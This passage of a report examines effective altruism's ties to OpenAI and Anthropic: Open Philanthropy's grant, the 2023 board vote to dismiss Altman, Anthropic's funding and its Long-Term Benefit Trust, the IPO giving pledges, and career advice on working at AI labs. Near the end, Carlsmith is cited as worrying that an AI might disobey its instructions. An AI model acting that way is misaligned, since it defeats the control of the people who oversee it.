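2. On the advice of its technical advisers, it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best.
3. If transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.
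4. Nobody could plan well for events ten years away, so a close relationship with OpenAI was worth more than any single research project.

The third step looks correct, since OpenAI became one of the most important AI companies in the world. But that doesn't show that one outside director can change what the company does.

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Open Philanthropy said that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on "advancing the state of the art". A good part of the $30 million must therefore have paid for more capable AI, or freed other money to do so. Open Philanthropy did not discuss in its published reasoning whether funding this work might bring dangerous AI closer.

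Open Philanthropy declared its conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties mattered to the decision because Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI was one of the two leading groups. The judgement could still have been right. Few people in 2017 knew enough about the field to advise a donor, and many of those who did worked for the companies.

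Open Philanthropy's grant was substantial compared with OpenAI's other donations. Musk gave under $45 million in all, or $38 million according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and other donors gave more than $90 million. If the $90 million includes the grant, Open Philanthropy gave about a third of the money that didn't come from Musk and a little over a fifth of the total. The grant was small compared with the $1 billion Microsoft put in in 2019. Before then, Musk had already told his colleagues that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

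Tallinn also offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research and met Amodei and others there regularly, but according to Semafor he never put money in.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask at the end of the three years whether its involvement had made a concrete difference, but there is little public evidence on the question. Supporters of the grant say that Karnofsky kept safety on the agenda and that confidentiality prevents a fuller answer. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but that OpenAI had also set useful precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place.

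### The vote to dismiss Altman

Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner joined the same year. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was now at a Georgetown University research centre that it funded. Karnofsky may have recommended her, but Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI had ended, and OpenAI did not have to keep a seat for Open Philanthropy's allies.

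Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined OpenAI's board in November 2018. She was a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Her seat was unrelated to the terms of the grant. She testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" when she joined (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Three other directors left during 2023, and the board did not replace them, leaving six members. On 17 November four of them voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive: Toner; McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman. With three seats vacant, a majority was four votes instead of five, and the two EA-aligned directors could not have reached it without both D'Angelo and Sutskever.

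The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. Toner gave several in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. At the trial in 2026, she and McCauley testified about the board's concerns over his honesty, according to *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* (Swift, 2026).

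Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, who was not a director and had no known involvement in effective altruism, supported part of this. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. Altman told the court he had not been trying to deceive the board and called the matter a misunderstanding.

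The stated reasons for the dismissal don't fit well with the view of many commentators that effective altruists were trying to slow AI down. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. Safety was still indirectly involved, because directors can't oversee it if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about it.

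Altman was back within five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at over $80 billion. Even Sutskever signed the staff's letter and said he regretted his part. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial* reports that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his terms for returning, which included the old board leaving and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, approving a new one. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

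The directors had complete formal authority over OpenAI, since they controlled the nonprofit that governed the company and had no obligations to shareholders. They could dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. Microsoft had no vote, but it could offer the staff jobs and the computing power to continue their work elsewhere, and this turned out to matter more than the directors' formal authority.

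Altman and Musk had once planned a stronger board. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws under which nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. He also wanted researchers' contracts to mention this rule. If Toner is right, seven years later the board did not even get advance notice of ChatGPT, the company's most important product. OpenAI could answer that it didn't consider ChatGPT dangerous, but then the company would be deciding for itself when the rule applied, which would make the rule of little use.

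OpenAI's safety staff had no more success. In July 2023 the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work on controlling superintelligent AI. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting and governance, had left in April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. Miles Brundage, who led work on preparing for AGI, left in October.

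Some departures from OpenAI added to the competition. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever, who had worked on making superintelligence safe at OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence to build it.

### Would DeepMind and OpenAI have found other money?

There is a fairly strong case that DeepMind needed its first investors in 2010. AI was unfashionable, and Hassabis spent a year preparing for one meeting with Thiel, which suggests that he had few alternatives. millicosm doubts that London's investors would have helped. But by the end of 2012, Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding tens of millions of dollars for three researchers, and Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire DeepMind.

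If Thiel had said no, Hassabis might have waited about two years for somebody else. That might have delayed AI progress by less than two years, because Hinton's students made their breakthrough without DeepMind. But DeepMind did produce some results early. Its AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, when most researchers had expected AI to need another ten years to master the game, according to Metz and colleagues.

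A delay at DeepMind might also have affected OpenAI. If Google had had no DeepMind to buy, Musk would have had one fewer grievance and Altman might have feared Google less. But Google would still have employed Hinton, and Musk would still have read Bostrom. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, and thinks Mallaby's book contains plenty of evidence that Altman and Musk started the race for their own reasons.

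OpenAI's start is a simpler case, because OpenAI was already running before Open Philanthropy gave it any money. It is less clear what difference Open Philanthropy's $30 million made between 2017 and 2019. People who think it made little difference point to the $1 billion in pledges and to Microsoft's later investment. They argue that without the grant, OpenAI would have asked its founding donors for more or set up its profit-making arm a little earlier. They also say that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and was not desperate for its money.

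Critics reply that most of the pledged money never arrived. OpenAI raised about $135 million of the promised $1 billion as a nonprofit, and when Musk left in February 2018 it suddenly needed new financing. It spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so the whole grant would cover about a year of work at that rate. During the three years of the grant, OpenAI's researchers built the first two GPT models, which helped make it attractive to investors.

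One critic compares research of this kind to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model good enough to attract large investors. With the $105 million or so OpenAI raised from everyone else, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵, or about 65%. The $30 million grant raises that to 1 − 0.99¹³⁵, or about 74%. If the full $1 billion had been available, the grant would have made almost no difference. The numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides care so much about whether the pledges were real.

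The urn model leaves out that investors will often give a laboratory a smaller sum for a good team and modest progress, even without a spectacular result. OpenAI had an outstanding team, so it would probably have survived without Open Philanthropy's money, though it might have had to accept worse terms from other funders.

The grant may not have sped OpenAI up. If the alternative was an earlier deal with Microsoft, the money may have kept OpenAI a nonprofit for some months longer and delayed the spending that followed the deal. At the trial, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, accepted that commercial AI needed huge amounts of computing power but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that the mission did require it. A year's worth of donations could postpone that decision but was far too little to make it unnecessary.

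On this evidence, the $30 million itself probably sped up or slowed down the race to artificial general intelligence by a matter of months. The grant may have had a larger effect as an endorsement, because it suggested to effective altruists that OpenAI was a good place to work.

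## Anthropic's ties to effective altruism: founders, investors, trustees and staff

Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism (EA) of any frontier AI company. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, EA-aligned investors led its first two funding rounds, and a former managing director of GiveWell chairs the trust that elects most of its board. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run it, both decline to call themselves effective altruists. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its founders and staff have promised charities many times what EA donors now give in a year.

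### Founders and staff

Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Daniela Amodei vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues left with them to establish Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists seven co-founders: the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the filing leaves out Ben Mann, although Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

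Several senior people have documented ties to effective altruism:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive, became involved with GiveWell in 2008, a year before Giving What We Can existed. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog on whether to give $10,000 to a group preventing tuberculosis in adults or to one vaccinating African children. He leaned towards the first, because he thought an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, and later changed his mind. He also advised Open Philanthropy.
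- Daniela Amodei, the president, is married to Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Their 2017 wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism".
- Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, met Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, recounts that they spent a car journey discussing how to investigate which charitable causes could do the most good.
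- Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher from Open Philanthropy who has written about his reasons, followed.

Much of the evidence on the Amodeis appears in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile essay that draws on a New York Times investigation. The Times also reported that other co-founders showed strong interest in effective altruism when they shared a house in San Francisco.

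Dario Amodei told a Times podcast in 2023 that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she wasn't an expert on the subject, didn't identify with the terminology and thought the term was a bit outdated. Shultz finds these statements absurd because Dario is a donor who once blogged for GiveWell and Daniela is married to GiveWell's co-founder.

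The siblings may be sincere, but their denials came after the FTX fraud and are weak evidence either way. The early evidence is mostly about charity. The 2010 blog post comparing tuberculosis with vaccines uses the kind of reasoning effective altruists use, but it doesn't show whether its writer would want to build AGI or slow it down.

Anthropic's hiring and pay also show signs of the movement's influence. In *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), a critic of effective altruism, writes that an interviewer asked one former employee whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. According to Stock, he couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer, so he said yes, then resigned before he received any shares. About half of the staff now take part in a programme for donating equity. Participation is a poor measure of how many are effective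 altruists, because the company adds up to three shares for every one an employee gives, which would tempt anyone who meant to give at all.

### The first money and what came after

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic said the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The center, now called Polaris Ventures according to the EA Forum, is a smaller EA-aligned funder.

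The second round closed on 29 April 2022 and raised $580 million (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). Sam Bankman-Fried led it and supplied about $500 million through FTX and its affiliates. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The round raised more than $14 million per employee, as Anthropic then had around 40 employees.

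After ChatGPT appeared, much larger investors took over as Anthropic's main funders. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by Augment, a company that deals in private shares. Google also built up a large stake. The blog post *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO* (2026) puts the last big private round at $65 billion, at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

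| Funding | Amount | Main investors | EA-aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, McClave, Schmidt | Probably large, since Tallinn led; exact split not public |
| Second round, April 2022 | $580 million | Bankman-Fried and colleagues, Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research, McClave | About 86% from Bankman-Fried alone |
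| Amazon's commitments, from 2023 | up to $33 billion | Amazon | None |
| Private round, 2026 | $65 billion | Large private investors | Negligible |
| Flotation, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Buyers on the stock market | Negligible |

The amounts for Amazon and the 2026 round may overlap. Anthropic had raised a total of $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a blogger who follows AI. The first two rounds raised $704 million together. Even if effective altruists had supplied all of that, they would have provided 0.5 per cent of the total.

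The largest EA-aligned investment in Anthropic was FTX's, and effective altruism earned nothing from it. When FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate took over a stake of roughly 8%. In 2024 the estate sold shares to institutional buyers for a reported $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors. If the estate had kept the stake, and later fundraising had diluted it by half, it would have been worth around $60 billion at the flotation.

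EA-aligned investors supplied a small share of the money Anthropic has raised, but they did so when the company had little other funding. In April 2022 ChatGPT's release was still seven months away, and no large technology company or ordinary venture capital firm had led either round. The founders might have raised the money elsewhere. Several had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, which was among the strongest credentials in the field, and Schmidt's investment in the first round shows that at least one rich investor outside the movement was interested. It is much less clear that anyone else would have invested $500 million at once.

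If Anthropic had raised only a fraction of that in 2022 and waited for the rush of investment after ChatGPT, it might have fallen about a year behind. OpenAI would still have released ChatGPT when it did, so the world's most capable models would have arrived at about the same time unless Anthropic's presence changed its rivals' pace.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

An ordinary company's shareholders elect its directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Anthropic's founders thought that this arrangement would push directors to put profit first, even if the company's AI might harm people who own no shares. They wrote a remedy into the documents for the first funding round and put a revised version into effect in 2023. The company describes it in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*:

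1. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company under Delaware law. Its directors may weigh the good of humanity against the shareholders' returns. But the law doesn't let humanity dismiss directors who fail to do so.
2. Anthropic therefore created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to a trust. Whoever holds this stock can elect and remove some of the directors. The number was to rise in stages until it made up a majority of the board within four years.
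3. Five trustees run the trust. They have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve for one year at a time and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five.
4. The directors whom the trustees elect then vote on the company's decisions like any others, including the choice of chief executive.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the trust the company's main innovation. Anthropic doesn't expect the trustees to deal with ordinary business. It says the trust can, for example, make sure leaders carefully test future models for catastrophic risks instead of "prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives".

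Most of the first five trustees had ties to effective altruism, of different kinds:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had been a managing director of GiveWell.
- Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, part of the group that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Paul Christiano had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, and had advised Open Philanthropy on its OpenAI grant.
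- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, had earlier founded a Georgetown research centre on AI and security. Open Philanthropy paid for almost all of its work, giving $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).
- Kanika Bahl runs Evidence Action, a global health charity of the kind that GiveWell recommends.

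By October 2026 only Shah was left. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had welcomed for his background in law and international affairs, had joined and left. Of the four sitting trustees, only Shah has worked for an EA organisation.

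The trustees have chosen directors from big business and government. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats and had chosen three directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

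The vacancy mattered because it left six directors, who could split three against three, and the company's rules let the chief executive break a tie. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors couldn't outvote the other three on most matters. The chief executive can't break a tie if he has a conflict of interest, as Dario Amodei presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied vote wouldn't dismiss him.

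Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the flotation, confirms the trust's right to elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to the filing, the trust has no vote on other matters put to shareholders and no share in the profits. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, under the filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy.

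Under the filing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust doesn't choose. A founder can give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how the Class F share votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, its votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

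When Anthropic first described the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. The company had not yet published the trust agreement when loops urged it to do so. Mowshowitz reads the later filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

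Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

So the trust gives effective altruists little power to steer Anthropic towards either speed or caution. The trustees could in principle elect directors who would dismiss Dario Amodei for moving too fast. OpenAI's directors also had the power to dismiss their chief executive, but they lost once the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face the same threat, and on Mowshowitz's reading the staff and founders could also overrule them by vote. Effective altruists also no longer make up most of the trustees.

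### The flotation and the promised giving

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the range it had advertised. It sold 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by the third day of trading, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

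Charities stand to receive shares in several ways. At the flotation price, the promises look like this:

| Source | What it has promised | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company | about $70 billion |
| Employees | Shares pledged through the donation programme | about $20 billion |
| Anthropic's match | One to three shares for each one an employee pledges | about $46 billion |
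| The seven co-founders | 80% of their personal equity | about $112 billion |

TechCrunch valued the first three at $156 billion when the share price was about $95. Canelakes repeated the calculation at $87.64 and got $144 billion. The whole network of EA donors that Moore surveyed moved nearly $2 billion in 2025, so even a small part of the new money would change the movement's finances.

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Dario Amodei announced it in a January 2026 essay about AI's risks, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the seven together hold about 1.69 billion shares; the lower figure in the title is based on the last private share price. In the filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions"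 of intent. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Because of the Class F share, they would keep almost all their control even after giving the shares away.

Little of this will reach charities soon. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year after the flotation. Staff can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which let donors take a tax deduction immediately but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

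It is also unclear how much will go to causes that effective altruists favour. The Public Benefit Fund belongs to Anthropic, which has talked of helping nonprofits and of paying particular groups of people directly, including workers affected by AI. A separate commitment of $50 million to charities around San Francisco began with gifts to a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. These may be good causes, but GiveWell's methods would be unlikely to select the toy programme.

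Employees seem more likely to follow EA advice. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile article, predicts that many will give through a few EA-aligned organisations, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which would make those organisations very powerful. Peter Singer is more positive about the prospect, and told Pollard that it was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to make a difference to extreme poverty.

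AI safety is a much smaller field than global health, so the donations could affect it more. TechCrunch put employees' own pledges at about $23 billion when the shares stood at $95. A tenth of that would be $2.3 billion before the company's match, nearly six times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. The tenth is a guess, but at that share Anthropic's employees could replace Moskovitz and Tuna as the field's main donors without devoting much of their wealth to it.

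### Safety groups and donors with Anthropic shares

The prospect of so much money strengthens Williams's complaint that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to lead the opposition to them. Groups that test AI models, study their dangers or lobby for laws depend largely on donations. If most of the donations come from people who grew rich at Anthropic, these groups have a reason to go easy on the company, even if no donor asks them to. The head of a small institute who needs next year's grant can guess which reports would displease donors.

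Until the donors sell their shares, they also lose money whenever a new law or a damaging report lowers the share price. The conflict of interest is clearest with the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic owns outright. A safety group that took the fund's money would be accepting a grant from a company it might need to criticise.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first round while paying for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, including grants to groups that advised governments on AI. According to the Washington Examiner, in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer gains personally if Anthropic does well. But as long as the charity keeps the shares, it has more to give away when their price rises, so the groups that rely on it still have an interest in Anthropic's success. Selling the shares and investing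 the proceeds elsewhere would remove that interest more fully.

Defenders of such funding answer that donors usually choose people who already agree with them, so a grant doesn't show that the donor bought anyone's opinion. The Washington Examiner concedes this about the Georgetown centre in an article otherwise critical of it. This is a fair reply to the charge of bribery, but a weaker one to the worry that money determines which opinions get heard. A donor doesn't have to change anyone's mind to do that, because funding only groups it agrees with can leave the others too small to matter.

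Tallinn is a better example for the defence. He led Anthropic's first funding round, but his priorities as a donor include restrictions on AI that could seriously hurt Anthropic's business. An investor can evidently fund efforts to restrain a company that made him money, but one man's willingness to do so is little evidence about the company's several thousand employees.

People who care about AI safety still criticise Anthropic. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, whose investigative work on AI safety Dario Amodei admires, publicly attacked the company over issues including $500 billion of deals for computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's long answer. Amodei conceded some mistakes, defended the rest of the record with a list of costly decisions, and wrote that something would be wrong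 if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. The exchange was civil, but it took place a month before the flotation. Critics' willingness to speak out will be tested more severely when the shares can be sold and their own budgets depend on them.

The employees' wealth doesn't seem to have kept them quiet so far. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires. Many of them held shares that a slowdown could have made less valuable. But they asked for a limit on both companies, which would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone. The statement is good evidence that rich employees will support rules for the whole industry, but much weaker evidence that they would pay someone to campaign against their own employer.

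## Career advice and the argument over working at AI companies

Effective altruism has supplied AI companies with people as well as money. Its student groups, courses and career advisers encourage graduates to work on AI, and some of those graduates take jobs at the companies whose products worry them. People in the movement have argued for years over whether anyone should take these jobs.

### From student group to AI company

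Recruitment often begins at universities, where effective altruist groups run discussion courses for students. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the Cambridge group, teaches introductory AI safety courses online. Fellowships such as MATS then pay people to do research for a few months under an experienced mentor. 80,000 Hours gives free one-to-one advice, makes a podcast and runs a job board.

In an invented but typical case, a computer science student joins her university's effective altruism group because she cares about global poverty, and first reads about AI risk there. She takes BlueDot's course in the evenings and talks to an adviser at 80,000 Hours, who suggests a fellowship. Her mentor on the fellowship works at an AI company, and a year later the company's safety team hires her. Real careers vary a good deal. Joe Carlsmith, for example, has an Oxford doctorate in philosophy and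 was a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*.

The available numbers give only a rough idea of how many people take this route. MATS's figure of over 80% of alumni in AI safety and security includes people at nonprofits and in government. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager reports that about 88% of its users since early 2025 had clicked only or mostly on jobs related to advanced AI, but many of those users may never have applied. Even a full count of effective altruists at AI companies would not show what they would have done without the advice. A programmer who found a job at OpenAI through the board might have applied there anyway.

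### Reasons to take the job and reasons to refuse it

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation rewrote in August 2024, gives arguments for and against working at one. Some safety research needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, and outsiders have less access to both. The companies also need people to write their rules for releasing models and to protect the models from theft. 80,000 Hours thinks a security engineer can do good even at an irresponsible company, because a stolen model would be even more dangerous.

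Some people go further and argue that helping a responsible company succeed is good, since the company can set an example or keep careless rivals from taking the lead. Another argument is that delay can backfire. If research slows while chip production continues, a later breakthrough could immediately run on far more computing power and leave less time to adapt.

The main argument against working at these companies is that they are trying to build the technology the applicant fears. 80,000 Hours expects "the overwhelming majority" of jobs there to speed up its development, including jobs in sales, recruitment and communications. Even research meant to make models safer can make them more useful and so easier to sell. Critics add that employing worried people gives a company moral cover, because it can point to them as proof that it takes the danger seriously.

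Money can also distort people's judgement. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", pay so high that people stay after they think they should leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing staff promise not to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Employees who own shares also have a conflict of interest when they test whether a model is safe to release, because they could lose a lot of money by reporting that it isn't.

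80,000 Hours also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses in a footnote. Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader deciding whether to work at Anthropic should know about this conflict, though it doesn't make the advice wrong, and much of the advice is unflattering to the companies.

### Would someone else have done the work?

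The replaceability argument for taking these jobs is that many people apply, so the company will hire somebody anyway, and it may as well be somebody who cares about safety. An example with invented numbers shows what this argument leaves out.

Suppose Ana would do 100 units of work a year for an AI company, and Ben, the next-best candidate, would do 90. If the company would certainly have hired Ben, Ana adds only 10 units. But if there is a 40% chance that the company would have thought Ben not good enough and left the post empty, the expected output from the post without Ana is 0.6 × 90 = 54 units, so she adds 46.

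Suppose Ben joins a rival whenever Ana takes a job he would have got, and adds 50 units there. The industry gains 46 + 0.6 × 50 = 76 units from Ana's decision, even though her own employer gains only 46. Most of the industry's gain disappears if she would otherwise have joined a rival herself.

80,000 Hours rejects the replaceability argument for similar reasons. It argues that a job offer is some evidence that a person will do the work better than the runner-up, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. It adds that if the work is harmful, common-sense morality gives a person a strong reason not to do it, even if someone else would.

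Another defence is that one person hardly matters. A contributor to 80,000 Hours' anonymous advice pointed out that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by a six-thousandth. This is fair for a single graduate, but an organisation that advises thousands of people has to consider their combined effect. Timing also matters, because one more person was a large addition to Anthropic in April 2022, when it had about 40 employees.

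The claim that a less careful person would otherwise get the job is most convincing when the job leaves room for judgement. If Ana decides which tests a model must pass before release, her caution could change what the company does. It makes no difference to the result if her job is to make training runs cheaper. And if Ben, who would otherwise have been hired, would have done most of the same harm, he would have done most of the same ordinary good too, so Ana can't discount the harm and take full credit for the good.

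### Which jobs 80,000 Hours lists

In February 2024, 80,000 Hours still said that working at an AI company could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and listed some such jobs. That May, Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI, and the company's agreements with departing staff became public. 80,000 Hours then cut the OpenAI listings on its job board to roles in information security and direct safety work.

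In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that this wasn't enough, because OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve any listings. Raemon found the case against listing Anthropic less clear. In the discussion, critics said that OpenAI could call almost any job "alignment" and that 80,000 Hours was taking its word for it. The board's manager answered that he did not expect the descriptions of OpenAI's safety teams to be plain lies, but would reconsider a team that published no relevant research within about a year.

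One commenter doubted that anyone who could do important safety work at OpenAI would need a job board to hear of the company. This is a good objection to the listings, but it also suggests that they did little to help OpenAI hire. They probably mattered most to people who were hesitating and took a listing as a sign of approval. 80,000 Hours reworded its warnings to make people less likely to read a listing that way.

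80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) said in posting the rewritten career guide on the EA Forum that events of the past year had made them more concerned about these companies. The guide now tells readers to avoid jobs outside safety unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping it. The job board's manager has since said that it doesn't list jobs making frontier companies' models more capable. It also won't use replaceability, the idea that a reader might do less damage than the next applicant, as a reason to list a harmful job.

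In July 2026 the board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its manager thinks AI could transform the world within five years and that experienced people would do more good working on it. The board still lists junior jobs in the other fields, partly in the hope that people will later use the skills in AI. The change should send more experienced people towards AI, but not all of them to AI companies, since 80,000 Hours also recommends government institutes, think tanks and nonprofits. Jobs at organisations with OpenAI's name may not involve building models either. For example, the movement's *Opportunities Board* has advertised a job at the OpenAI Foundation directing grants for safety research, at $220,000 to $300,000 a year.

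### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025, after almost seven years, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains his decision and puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He writes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not let Anthropic or anyone else build superintelligence yet.

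He went because he thought Claude's character would matter more as models grew more powerful, and that a philosopher could help shape it. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A company at the frontier can study dangerous behaviour in its own models, publish what it finds and support regulation, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic. But he warns that this comparison can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which is the problem of Ana and Ben applied to a whole company. He thinks some people could be right to work at Anthropic even if it did more harm than good.

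Carlsmith grants a good deal to the other side:

- The document he is writing may not address the main danger, which is that an AI will disobey its instructions, however good they are.
- Anthropic already employs a worryingly large share of the people who work on AI safety. This could lead to groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise it. He accepts that he is adding to the problem.
- His colleagues could change his mind through social pressure and not good arguments. He takes some comfort in having published his main views before he joined.
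- Outsiders may think he approves of Anthropic more than he does. He wrote the post partly to prevent this, and agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there.
- Shares could make him less willing to push for anything that hurts the business.

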